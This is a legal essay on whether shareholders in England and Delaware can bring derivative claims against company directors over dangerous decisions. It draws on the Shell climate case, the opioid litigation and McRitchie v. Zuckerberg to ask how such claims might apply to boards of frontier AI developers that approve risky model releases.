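# Climate and public-harm lawsuits against company directors as precedents for catastrophic AI risk

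## Directors' duties and the derivative claim in England and Delaware

A derivative claim is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on behalf of a company, usually against its directors. Any money won goes to the company. In recent years shareholders have used such claims to challenge business decisions that endanger the public. The environmental charity ClientEarth tried to sue Shell's directors in England over their handling of climate change, and two funds sued directors of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen in Delaware over its role in the American opioid epidemic.

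Companies that build artificial intelligence may face decisions of the same kind. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes or enables mass death or comparably vast damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose its board approves the release of a model that may cause many deaths. Can a shareholder have a court review the decision?

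A shareholder can sometimes sue directors on the company's behalf over a dangerous decision, but never simply because it was dangerous. The shareholder must show that the directors wronged the company and must also overcome the rule that a company decides for itself whether to sue. England and Delaware both impose these requirements but apply them differently.

### Who holds the right to sue

Under section 170 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the directors of an English company owe their general duties to the company, not to the public. Someone injured by the company's product may be able to sue the company for negligence, but cannot sue a director for breaching a duty owed to the company.

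A shareholder is only slightly better placed to sue a director, because the right to sue belongs to the company, which normally acts through its board. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Mr Justice Trower (2023) called this one of the most basic principles of company law and treated the derivative claim, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, as an exception to it. In his reading, Parliament wanted a clear procedure for shareholders who need one but did not want to encourage lawsuits against directors. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Justice Holland (2006) reached a similar conclusion from Delaware's corporation statute, which puts a company's business under the direction of its board. A shareholder who sues for the company therefore takes a decision away from the board.

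If the decision to sue were left to the board, directors would often be deciding whether to sue themselves. The derivative claim lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf instead, but both legal systems restrict it. In England, the shareholder needs the court's permission to continue the claim and must first show a prima facie case. In Delaware, a shareholder who has not first asked the board to sue must show demand futility, meaning that at least half the board could not decide impartially.

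### The English rules

Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to act in the way they honestly believe will best promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (shareholders) as a whole. Because the test is the director's own belief, a judge cannot find a breach merely because they would have decided differently. In forming that belief, the director must have regard to the decision's long-term consequences, employees' interests, relations with suppliers and customers, the effect on the community and the environment, the company's reputation for high standards of conduct, and fairness between shareholders. The government's notes to the section, in the *Commentary on Individual Duties*, use the usual name for this approach, "enlightened shareholder value", and state that the list is not exhaustive.

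A director must therefore consider danger to the public when deciding what is good for the company. Where a company's purposes go beyond its members' benefit, the section requires the director to pursue those purposes.

Section 174 of the *Companies Act 2006* adds a duty to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge and experience expected of someone in the director's role, plus any more that the director actually has. A director with no technical background must still meet the ordinary standard for the role, and a machine-learning specialist on the same board must meet a higher one.

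Sections 260 to 264 of the *Companies Act 2006* govern derivative claims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A shareholder may bring one over a director's negligence, default, breach of duty or breach of trust. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, the claimant need not show that the director profited or that the wrongdoers control most of the shares. A shareholder can sue over events that happened before they bought their shares, or over an act that the directors have only proposed. In principle, someone could therefore buy shares in an English AI company today and sue over a release planned for next month.

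Such a claim would meet resistance at the permission stage. After starting the claim, the shareholder must apply to the court for permission to continue it, and a judge first considers the application on the papers. The company is not yet a party, though it may send written submissions, normally at its own expense. If the shareholder's evidence shows no prima facie case, the judge must dismiss the application, and the shareholder has seven days to ask for reconsideration at an oral hearing. If the evidence does show one, the company and the directors join the proceedings, the court may direct the company to provide evidence, and a full permission hearing takes place before any trial.

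Much depends on the words "prima facie case", and Trower assembled their meaning from earlier judgments:

- The case must be one "for giving permission". Lewison J had explained, in *Iesini v Westrip Holdings*, that the shareholder must therefore show two things to the same standard: the company has a sound claim, and a director's default or breach gave rise to it.
- A case is prima facie if it would entitle the claimant to judgment in the absence of any answer from the defendant. David Richards J, who gave this definition in *Abouraya v Sigmund*, considered it a higher test than a "seriously arguable" case.
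- The judge takes the shareholder's evidence at its "reasonable highest". That allows a critical reading, and the judge need not assume that the alleged facts are true.

Another judge had described the hurdle as "not a high one", and the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* present it as a way to dismiss unmeritorious claims early. Trower accepted that such descriptions had their use, but held that the shareholder carries a burden of evidence from the start. This is awkward for a claim about a disaster that has not yet happened, because the best evidence of what the directors knew and discussed is probably in the company's files, and the court can direct the company to provide evidence only after the claim has cleared the hurdle.

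Section 263 sets the test for permission itself. The court must refuse permission if a person acting under section 172 would not pursue the claim, or if the company authorised the conduct in advance or ratified it afterwards. Ratification requires a shareholder vote that excludes the votes of the director concerned and of anyone connected to the director. If neither bar applies, the judge weighs factors including whether the shareholder is acting in good faith, how much importance a director following section 172 would attach to the claim, whether the company has decided not to sue, and whether the shareholder could sue in his or her own right. The judge must have particular regard to the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the matter. Trower held that these discretionary factors also count at the initial filter.

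Section 172 requires directors to pursue the company's success as they honestly see it. When a shareholder accuses them of failing to do so, the court also uses the section to assess the lawsuit, asking whether someone with the same aim would think it worth continuing. A claim with some merit can therefore fail because the litigation would do the company more harm than good.

### Where the AI developers are incorporated

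Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and American courts generally judge directors' duties by the law of the state where the company was formed, wherever it does business. Delaware law matters for AI because several major developers were formed there or have reorganised there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives Delaware as its state of incorporation in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that registered its shares for public sale. OpenAI reorganised its business as a Delaware company in October 2025, and Google's parent, Alphabet, was formed as a Delaware company in 2015.

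Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The closest English rule is the provision in section 172 for companies with purposes beyond their members' benefit.

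Delaware law does not govern the directors of every AI company. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and xAI is now its AI division, according to RTTNews' *DOJ Backs SpaceX In NAACP Pollution Lawsuit Over XAI Data Centers*. SpaceX has adopted a new and untested scheme that steers shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration. Lawyers expect a challenge to the scheme, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Delaware decisions may well influence a Texas judge but would not be binding.

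### The Delaware rules

Delaware directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves of the material facts before making a decision and to act prudently. They breach it only if they are grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and not to put their own interests ahead of the company's.

When courts apply these duties, they defer to directors' honest business decisions, even when the judge might have decided otherwise. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. It reviews the decision more closely only if the plaintiff rebuts that presumption. Company charters also usually remove directors' liability in damages for carelessness, as section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation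 statute permits, so plaintiffs who want damages for a dangerous decision must in practice show bad faith.

Demand futility comes before any of this reaches trial. A shareholder may ask the board to sue, but must then show that the directors were wrong to refuse. The alternative is to sue without asking and persuade the court that asking would have been pointless. The test now comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a decision about the board of Facebook, then a Delaware company. The court puts three questions about each director in office:

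1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or who faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the board, the shareholder may proceed with the claim. Facebook had nine directors. The company did not argue that three of them, including Mark Zuckerberg, could have been impartial, and the plaintiff conceded that two others could. The plaintiff therefore had to disqualify two of the remaining four, and failed. The Delaware Supreme Court held that one director's long service, early investment and alleged close friendship with Zuckerberg did not raise a reasonable doubt about his independence. Ties to a founder must be strong enough to affect the director's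 judgement, which matters in the AI industry because founders often sit on the board.

In a lawsuit over a dangerous product, the decisive question will often be whether the directors face liability. A personal benefit means a financial gain that the other shareholders do not share equally, so a general rise in the share price does not count. The risk of liability must also be real. If the charter has removed damages for carelessness, a complaint that shows only carelessness puts the directors at little risk, and they keep the decision whether to sue. In Delaware, the shareholder must therefore eventually prove bad faith, and alleging it convincingly is often the only way to start the lawsuit.

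A strong claim is not enough either because, as the court pointed out, an impartial board may decide that even a claim likely to succeed is not worth the company's time and money.

A Delaware shareholder's complaint must set out particular facts, but the judge assumes at this stage that those facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. An English judge deciding whether there is a prima facie case does not have to read the claim so favourably. Delaware shareholders can also demand to inspect company records before they sue, which is how they get the particular facts they need.

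### Bad faith, oversight claims and the Massey claim

Bad faith means conscious disregard of a duty, not carelessness or poor judgement. Holland repeated three examples from an earlier case about the Walt Disney Company: a director who acts for a purpose other than the company's interests, one who intends to break the law, and one who knows of a duty to act and deliberately does nothing.

The last of these is the basis of the oversight claim, which covers harm that directors allowed to happen. It is also called a Caremark claim, after a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for company disputes. In *Stone v. Ritter* the Delaware Supreme Court approved the claim and held that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the plaintiff must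 show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

The judge in *Caremark* thought this theory was possibly the hardest in company law on which to win a judgment. He defended that difficulty, arguing that an easier test would discourage good people from serving on boards. Holland also warned against treating a bad outcome as proof of bad faith, since employees can break the law even when the board supervises them honestly. According to a note in the Open Casebook, an online teaching text, one might say that Delaware's duty of care never compels a director to act, because inaction breaches a duty only when it amounts to disloyalty. In England, by contrast, a failure to act that is only careless can be the basis for a derivative claim.

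Delaware judges now use the term "red-flags claim" for a claim that directors knew of signs of wrongdoing and consciously did nothing. Vice Chancellor Laster (2022) defined it in *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis*, part of the opioid litigation. He wrote that directors cannot consciously ignore evidence that the company is suffering or will suffer harm, and ignored evidence of law-breaking is the plainest example. His judgment dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court later reversed it.

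A Massey claim alleges that directors knowingly had the company seek profit by breaking the law, which is worse than neglect. The claim is named after a 2011 decision about Massey Energy, from which Laster took the maxim that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors who choose to break the law for profit are disloyal to the company, however large the profit, and courts do not defer to that choice.

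Shapira (2025) notes in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that a Massey claim is technically not an oversight claim, though courts and lawyers tend to group the two together and both require bad faith. Directors seldom write down that they mean to ignore a danger or break a rule, so judges infer their state of mind from other evidence. If the claim is that the board had no reporting system, judges look at how central the neglected risk was to the business. If the claim is that directors ignored red flags, they look at how clear the warnings were and how closely they matched the harm that followed. For a Massey claim, they look at how clear the law was and how pervasively the company broke it.

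A frontier developer could release a very dangerous model without breaking any law, in which case no Massey claim would be available. It is less certain whether an oversight claim would be. Laster's definition refers to harm to the company in general, so it could cover a well-founded warning that a model will cause a disaster and ruin its maker. But according to Shapira, it is an unanswered question whether directors' oversight duties cover business risks at all, or only clear illegality.

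## Harm to the company and harm to the public

A derivative claim has to be about a wrong to the company, so deaths, illness and damage to other people's property count only when they also harm the company. That harm can include damages paid to victims, fines, lost customers, or a reputation bad enough to make lenders and regulators wary.

AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay about $6.4 billion to settle claims over its part in the opioid epidemic, and its shareholders sued the directors over the company's losses. If no government had pursued the company, just as many people would have died, but the shareholders would have had much less to claim.

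ClientEarth exists to protect the environment, but it too had to argue its case against Shell's directors in financial terms. It described climate change in its evidence as a financial risk to Shell from physical damage, the economy's move away from fossil fuels, lawsuits and lost productivity. Demand for oil and gas might fall, governments might restrict drilling, and assets Shell had already bought might no longer be viable. Trower accepted that there was a prima facie case that Shell faced material and foreseeable risks of this kind, and Shell broadly agreed. But ClientEarth recognised that it also had to show that the directors' approach would harm Shell's members.

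Harm to the public can increase while harm to the company decreases. If governments did little about climate change, the public would suffer more, but Shell would face less risk from new regulation and falling demand. A claim based on those risks would then be weaker.

### What "have regard to" adds

Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to have regard to the company's effect on the community and the environment. Trower read this as a requirement to weigh that effect, among many competing considerations, when deciding how best to promote the company's success for its members. ClientEarth had argued for stricter duties, including one to give climate risk "appropriate weight". Trower rejected this argument because directors acting in good faith decide for themselves how much weight to give each consideration.

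The words still have some effect. A director who never asked whether a product might kill people has skipped a step that the statute requires, and a shareholder could rely on that omission. The section also helps directors who turn down a profitable but dangerous project. If shareholders complain, the directors can point to the community's interests and the company's long-term reputation.

Section 172 sets no limit on the harm a company may risk. Directors can consider a danger to the public, honestly conclude that the project will still benefit the members, and go ahead without breaching it.

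### Fossil fuels in a pension fund

In *McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme*, the claimants failed because they could not show a loss to the company whose directors they wanted to sue. That company is the trustee that runs the Universities Superannuation Scheme, one of Britain's largest private pension funds. The claimants, Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, were academics with pensions in the fund. They asked for declarations that the directors had breached their duty by having no plan to sell the fund's fossil-fuel investments, and that this had caused the company loss.

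The claimants could not use the derivative procedure in the *Companies Act 2006* because it is only for a company's members. The trustee company had no shareholders, and its only members were its directors. The claimants therefore relied on older rules that judges had developed. Those rules required that the company had suffered a loss, that the claimants had suffered a corresponding loss, and that the directors had benefited improperly from the breach.

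The Court of Appeal refused permission in July 2023. According to the entry *McGaughey & Davies v. Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited* in Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits, the court found no prima facie case that the alleged breaches had caused the trustee company any loss, so the claim failed at the first stage. The court also doubted that the directors had furthered their own interests. It thought the claimants were really challenging the company's investment policy and should have done so directly, by suing for breach of trust.

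The claimants had trouble showing a loss because the trustee company and the pension fund are legally distinct, so when the fund's investments fall in value, the loss belongs to the fund and the people who depend on it. McGaughey (2025), in *Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims*, argues that this distinction ignores the economics, since the fund pays for the trustee company and the company has less to manage when the fund loses money. He notes that when Russia invaded Ukraine, the fund sold or gave up most of about £450 million in assets, including shares in Russian companies such as Lukoil.

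He also argues that the loss rule is wrong, because a director can break the company's constitution or misuse a power without causing the company a loss. He cites older cases in which courts allowed claims of that kind. He lost the case he is writing about, but the objection is reasonable. The claim might still have failed if the court had accepted it. Outer Temple's *Milestone Court of Appeal judgment published in McGaughey & Davies v USSL*, a note from barristers' chambers with members on both sides, reports that the Court of Appeal upheld a judgment that also found no prima facie breach of duty.

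The ruling would not by itself stop a shareholder in an English AI company from challenging a planned release. The shareholder would use the procedure in the *Companies Act 2006*, which covers proposed acts and does not expressly require a loss. But the court must refuse permission to continue the claim if a director seeking the company's success would not continue it. Such a director has little reason to do so when the harm would fall almost entirely on people outside the company.

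### A release that benefits the company

Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to earn $5 billion by releasing an AI model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The public's expected loss, which is the damage multiplied by its probability, is $100 billion.

The company's expected loss is far smaller, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Victims might win a judgment for the full $10 trillion, but they could collect at most about $50 billion, since limited liability means shareholders do not have to pay the rest. The company's expected loss is therefore at most 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion.

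| | Company | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest loss | $50 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance of disaster | $0.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Chance of disaster at which the expected loss equals the $5 billion gain | 10% | 0.05% |

A board that weighs only company value expects to gain $4.5 billion by releasing the model, so it releases it. Once the public's loss is included, the expected harm exceeds the expected gain by $95 billion, leaving aside any benefit to users. Company value alone would give the board a reason to stop only if it put the chance of disaster above 10%. For the public, the expected harm outweighs the gain at any chance above 0.05%.

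Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to avoid it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Higher fines do not solve it, because a bankrupt company cannot pay them. Reputational damage does not solve it either, because it cannot push the company's value below zero.

The problem is much smaller when the company can afford to pay for the harm. If the possible damage were $40 billion and the law made the company pay all of it, the company and the public would have the same expected loss of $0.4 billion. Directors who cared only about company value would then take all of the public's loss into account. The opioid litigation is an imperfect guide to catastrophic AI risk because AmerisourceBergen could pay its settlement and stay in business.

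A duty to promote company value does not require directors to refuse the release in the example, though real directors might well do so. They could care about the victims or fear for their own lives, and many would not risk a $50 billion company to earn $5 billion.

### The diversified investor's argument

Many of the company's shareholders might lose from the release, because they also own shares in other companies that the disaster would damage. If half of the $10 trillion fell on listed companies, investors who owned shares across the whole stock market would face an expected loss of $50 billion, ten times the gain. If directors owed their duties to shareholders as owners of many companies, they would have to count that loss.

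In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Meta shareholder James McRitchie argued before the Delaware Court of Chancery that directors should manage the company in the way that is best for the economy as a whole. He began with the usual statement that directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. He reasoned that stockholders are investors, that sensible investors diversify, and that the value of a diversified portfolio follows the whole economy. If that was too great a change for every company, he suggested starting with those large enough to affect the whole economy.

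McRitchie relied on documents that a whistleblower had taken from Meta. According to press reports on the documents, Meta's own research found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. A change to Facebook's algorithm reportedly increased use of the site and made it "an angrier place". McRitchie alleged that Meta put its own value ahead of preventing harms like these and made its other investors poorer.

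An ordinary derivative claim would have been little use to him, because he alleged that the directors had benefited Meta, raising its share price and profits at the expense of its shareholders' other investments. He also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock. Mark Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $67.6 billion, and even outside directors had to own at least $750,000 worth. If the court had agreed that they had a conflict, the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

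Meta's directors replied that they ran the company for its own value because Delaware law required it. Vice Chancellor Laster agreed and dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, an idea so basic that no Delaware judge had felt the need to state it. His best evidence came from merger disputes, in which Delaware courts treat a director with a financial interest on the other side of the deal as having a conflict. If directors served diversified investors, owning shares in both companies could make them better suited to judge the deal. Laster added that Delaware Supreme Court decisions prevented him from changing the rule. No appeal appears to have followed.

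He also wrote that stockholders "do not entrust their hopes and dreams to the corporation", only their capital, and that the directors' task is to make that capital grow. On this view, even a danger to the shareholders' own lives would count as a harm to the company only if it also threatened the company's value.

McRitchie's strongest point, Laster thought, was about externalities, the costs that a business imposes on others and does not pay for itself. He called them a serious concern but gave several reasons for dealing with them outside company law:

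- Directors may already consider society's interests when these affect the company's long-term value, and a company that becomes a "pariah" will not do well for long.
- What is good for a portfolio can be bad for the public. Laster took this point from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who observe that competing companies could please an investor who owns them all by producing less and charging more.
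- Legislatures can regulate harmful conduct directly, and Delaware supports them by treating directors who knowingly break the law for profit as disloyal.
- Companies can choose where to incorporate. If Delaware made its company law a tool for controlling externalities, those that objected could leave.

The point about portfolios is sound, and it also applies to catastrophic risk. A duty to diversified investors would count a death mainly by its effect on share prices. The "pariah" argument is weaker here because, in the worked example, the company's ruin costs its shareholders at most $50 billion, however much the public comes to hate it. Laster's preference for regulation makes sense where regulation exists, but his approach leaves a gap when a new technology becomes dangerous before a legislature has acted.

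Meta's charter exempted its directors from damages for carelessness, but Laster said that this would not have protected them if McRitchie had been right about their duty. They had deliberately pursued company value, and if that was the wrong goal, they had conceivably acted in bad faith.

Laster pointed out that companies could adopt McRitchie's rule voluntarily. A charter can limit a company's purpose, restrict its directors' powers or change whom their duties are meant to benefit. He drafted a purpose clause confining a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy. If the directors broke such a clause, a shareholder could ask the court to declare their actions void. An AI developer's founders could presumably write a similar clause about dangerous models.

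### The public benefit corporation

Delaware also offers an alternative, the public benefit corporation. Section 365 of the state's corporation statute, in the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), requires such a company's board to weigh harm to other people alongside shareholders' financial interests. In the worked example, the board would have to weigh the public's expected loss of $100 billion against the company's gain of $5 billion. Directors who accepted those figures would probably struggle to justify the release.

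But section 365 gives the people who would suffer the harm no claim against the directors, even though the directors must consider their interests. Under section 367, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (Delaware Code, 2023), only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company, alone or together, may sue to enforce this duty. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million, whichever is less. For the $50 billion company in the example, a stock market listing would cut the required stake from $1 billion to $2 million.

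A large fund could easily hold that much, but it might not want to sue. The release is worth $4.5 billion to the company, so a shareholder who stopped it would probably lower the value of their own shares. Investors with broad portfolios have the best financial reason to sue, but Laster held that an ordinary company's directors need not serve those investors' interests.

If a shareholder did sue, the standard would be very forgiving to directors. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed, they have no personal interest in it, and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict of interest. A charter can exempt directors from damages, but not for acts in bad faith. A director without a conflict who fails to balance interests as the statute requires has not acted in bad faith for this purpose,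 unless the charter says otherwise. A public benefit corporation can therefore protect directors from damages even when they fail to meet the balancing requirement, whereas McRitchie's theory would have exposed them to damages for pursuing the wrong goal.

The protection from damages also makes demand futility harder to show, and section 367 does not remove that requirement. Because the section also mentions individual actions, a shareholder might try to avoid the requirement by suing in their own right for a court order. No Delaware court appears to have held directors liable for striking the balance badly, and it is unclear how much public harm would persuade a judge that no sensible person could have approved a decision.

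The board must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The Delaware Code does not require the company to publish the report or use an outside standard, though the company's charter or bylaws may. A report could give shareholders some evidence for a lawsuit, although two years is a long time in AI development.

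Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. If its stock is listed on a national exchange, a shareholder or group holding $2 million of it meets the ownership requirement for suing to enforce that duty. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of its directors without winning a lawsuit. The company describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Investors may put pressure on the company in the other direction. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance other interests could lead some investors to value its shares less highly.

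OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Its terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California go further than section 365. On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. If the directors in the worked example treated the release as a safety question, they would have to disregard the $5 billion gain.

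## Deference to directors' judgement: the climate claim against Shell's board

Nobody in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* seriously disputed that climate change could damage Shell, and Trower accepted a prima facie case that the risk was material and foreseeable. ClientEarth lost because it failed to show that the directors' response to the risk breached a duty. Someone suing the directors of an AI company could face the same difficulty. They might prove that the board knew a model was dangerous without proving that its decision to release the model breached a duty.

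The case ended without a trial, and Shell's directors never had to give evidence. On 12 May 2023, after reading the papers, Trower refused ClientEarth permission to continue the claim. ClientEarth used its right to an oral hearing, and he refused again on 24 July, in a judgment that repeats much of the first. In November 2023 the Court of Appeal declined to hear an appeal.

### Shell's strategy and ClientEarth's criticisms

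In April 2021 Shell published an energy transition strategy with the target of becoming a net-zero energy business by 2050, which meant cutting or offsetting all of its greenhouse gas emissions. The board described the target as consistent with the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. ClientEarth objected to Shell's plans for the years before 2050, not to the target itself.

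Companies sort their emissions into three "scopes". For Shell, Scope 1 covers direct emissions, such as those from producing oil and gas. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy that Shell uses, and Scope 3 covers emissions from customers' use of its products. Most of an oil company's emissions are in Scope 3. Shell planned to halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030, but it had no target before 2050 for total Scope 3 emissions. Instead, it aimed for a 20% cut by 2030 in the carbon intensity of its products, meaning the emissions per unit of energy sold.

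Lower carbon intensity does not guarantee lower emissions. If Shell cut intensity by 20% and sold 25% more energy, its total emissions would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). ClientEarth therefore alleged that the directors had breached their duties by failing to set a proper interim target for Scope 3 emissions.

ClientEarth also alleged that the strategy gave Shell no reasonable basis for reaching net zero. Shell had 27 significant oil and gas projects under construction, holding an estimated 2.48 billion barrels of oil, and had discovered other fields, with almost 6.1 billion barrels, that it might develop. ClientEarth cited International Energy Agency documents as evidence that existing fields and those under construction could supply all the oil and gas needed if the world met the Paris goal. On that view, Shell was spending money on assets that might become worthless, or "stranded". Only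 12% to 14% of its capital spending went to its renewables and energy solutions business. The strategy also relied on capturing carbon and on paying for projects such as forests to offset emissions. ClientEarth argued that neither would help if Shell's fossil-fuel business lost its value, and that the only proper way to reduce the risk was to shrink that business. Its witness accepted, however, that Shell's auditors considered the risk from stranded assets to be low.

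ClientEarth's remaining allegation was that the directors had prepared no plan to comply in time with a Dutch court's order of May 2021. The order required Shell to cut the group's emissions, including those of its customers, by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030.

### Six proposed climate duties

ClientEarth relied on the two general duties in the *Companies Act 2006*, to promote the company's success (section 172) and to use reasonable care, skill and diligence (section 174). It argued that, for a company such as Shell, these included six more specific duties:

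1. to base judgements about climate risk on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion;
2. to give climate risk appropriate weight;
3. to take reasonable measures to protect Shell's long-term profitability and resilience as the world economy moved towards the 1.5°C goal;
4. to adopt strategies that were reasonably likely to meet Shell's own climate targets;
5. to make sure that present and future directors could reasonably control those strategies;
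6. to make sure that Shell took reasonable steps to comply with its legal obligations.

Shell objected that these duties were too vague to enforce against individual directors. It also argued that they took away the directors' freedom to decide how much weight to give each consideration, and added needless detail to the statutory duty of care.

At the hearing, ClientEarth changed its argument. It now said that the duties followed from the board's own decision that Shell needed a climate strategy to protect its value. Even if a court should not choose Shell's strategy, ClientEarth argued, it could still make the directors carry out the one they had chosen. Shell replied that this made no sense, because decisions about how to carry out a strategy are business decisions too.

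Trower agreed with Shell. Adopting a strategy did not change the directors' underlying duties, and they had to keep an open mind about many competing considerations. The six duties would have given climate risk priority over the other considerations, which the *Companies Act 2006* does not do.

ClientEarth's revised argument would have created a bad incentive, though it has some appeal because asking whether a board is following its own plan seems less intrusive than writing a plan for it. A company that set an ambitious climate target would have exposed its directors to a lawsuit that a company with no target would have avoided. AI developers would face the same incentive, and several have published policies on when a model is too dangerous to release. On Trower's reasoning, adopting such a policy would not by itself give the board of an English developer a new duty to the company to follow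 it. A shareholder could still use the policy as evidence of what the directors knew and what they once thought prudent.

### Honest decisions and reasonable decisions

An honest but unreasonable decision does not breach section 172, because the duty depends on what the director believes. ClientEarth had argued that it could establish a breach by proving the directors had acted irrationally. Trower rejected this. If a decision makes no sense, a judge may infer that the director did not really believe in it, but irrationality is only evidence of bad faith, not a breach in itself. Trower quoted Lord Wilberforce's remark in a 1974 case: "There is no appeal on merits from management decisions to courts of law".

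Suppose a director votes to release a powerful AI model because the chief executive, whom she trusts, has told her it is safe. She asks no questions and ignores a report from the company's safety team. If she sincerely believes the release is good for the company, she does not breach section 172, however foolish her decision. A shareholder would have to rely on the duty of care in section 174.

Under section 174, a judge must decide whether the decision was outside the range reasonably open to the directors at the time, not simply what a sensible director would have done, because sensible directors often disagree. Trower stated the test strictly, requiring ClientEarth to make a prima facie case that the directors had no basis for reasonably concluding that their actions were in Shell's interests. If most competent boards would have delayed an AI release but some would have gone ahead, going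 ahead is still within the range.

This test is tougher on directors in theory than Delaware's gross negligence standard, but the difference may be small in practice. That is because an English shareholder has to meet the test at the permission stage without access to the company's documents, and Trower expected ClientEarth to do so with strong evidence.

### What ClientEarth failed to prove

Most of ClientEarth's evidence came in a long statement by Paul Benson, one of its senior lawyers. He summarised what scientists, energy agencies and financial analysts had written, and explained why ClientEarth thought Shell's plans were inadequate. But he said he was not an expert in climate science, economics, oil and gas prices, accounting or carbon markets. Trower accepted that the criticisms were sincere but gave them very little weight as evidence, because Benson had presented other people's opinions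 as facts and neither he nor ClientEarth was qualified to give an expert opinion.

ClientEarth argued that it was unreasonable to demand expert evidence so early in the case. Trower replied that the charity had chosen to accuse eleven people of a decision so unreasonable that no proper board could have made it. He drew a loose comparison with claims against professionals, which courts sometimes throw out if no expert supports them. Expert evidence is a fair demand to make of a charity with experienced lawyers, and a future claimant could meet it by paying for a report. But an expert who had seen only Shell's public documents might still have struggled to say how the directors had reached their decisions.

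The second problem was that there was no universally accepted method for reaching Shell's targets. Benson accepted that there was no single agreed way to judge whether a company's plans were consistent with the Paris Agreement. Without expert evidence or an agreed method, Trower found it very difficult to conclude that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's approach. He did not hold that a claim requires universal agreement on the method.

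This reasoning would give the directors of AI companies wide discretion. Researchers have no agreed way to estimate the chance that a new model will cause mass death, so competent experts could give a board very different figures. A decision based on any of them might fall within the range of reasonable decisions. This uncertainty makes it harder to prove that a board was unreasonable to accept the risk.

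ClientEarth's third failure was to concentrate on climate risk and say little about the other things Shell's directors had to consider. A company of Shell's size faces many risks, and spending less on oil and gas would affect its profits, its customers and its ability to invest. Trower thought that ClientEarth had to explain how the directors had gone so badly wrong in balancing these considerations, and that it had made no real attempt to. He called that balancing a "classic management decision" which courts are ill-equipped to interfere with.

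A claim about a single AI release might overcome this objection more easily. Shell's strategy covered decades of investment, and changing one part of it would have affected the rest. If credible experts told a board that a release had a one-in-five chance of destroying the company within a year, the effect on customer relations or next quarter's revenue would hardly matter. Trower repeated an earlier judge's statement that courts should leave the weighing to directors "except in a clear case". He did not say what a clear case would look like, but such a release might be one.

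ClientEarth complained that Shell's policies and targets were inadequate. This also weakened any claim that the directors had ignored the environment, because it assumed that they had considered the issue and adopted some policies and targets. For the same reason, an AI company's board that has received a risk assessment, discussed it and recorded its reasons will be much harder to sue than one that never asked for an assessment, even if both release the same model.

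### The duty to obey the Dutch court

A board's freedom to make business decisions might seem irrelevant once a court has ordered the company to act. ClientEarth argued that a director who knows of a court order has a duty to take reasonable steps to see that the company obeys it. It relied on an English case about when directors can be in contempt of court because their company disobeyed an order.

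Trower thought the contempt case was irrelevant because it concerned what directors owe the court, while ClientEarth was trying to enforce what they owed Shell. English law governed those duties because Shell is an English company, and English law imposed no separate duty to make the company obey a foreign court. Even if Dutch law had imposed one, the question would still have been whether the directors' response to the order had breached their ordinary duties under English law.

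Section 172 also requires directors to have regard to the company's reputation for high standards of business conduct, which ClientEarth argued should include obeying courts. But the Dutch court had left Shell "total freedom" to decide how to make the cuts and had accepted that Shell was not currently acting unlawfully. A Dutch law professor who wrote in support of ClientEarth did not mention the passage about Shell's freedom. ClientEarth also cited public remarks by Shell's former chief executive, but Trower thought they came nowhere near showing that the directors did not genuinely intend to make the best efforts the order required to cut customers' emissions.

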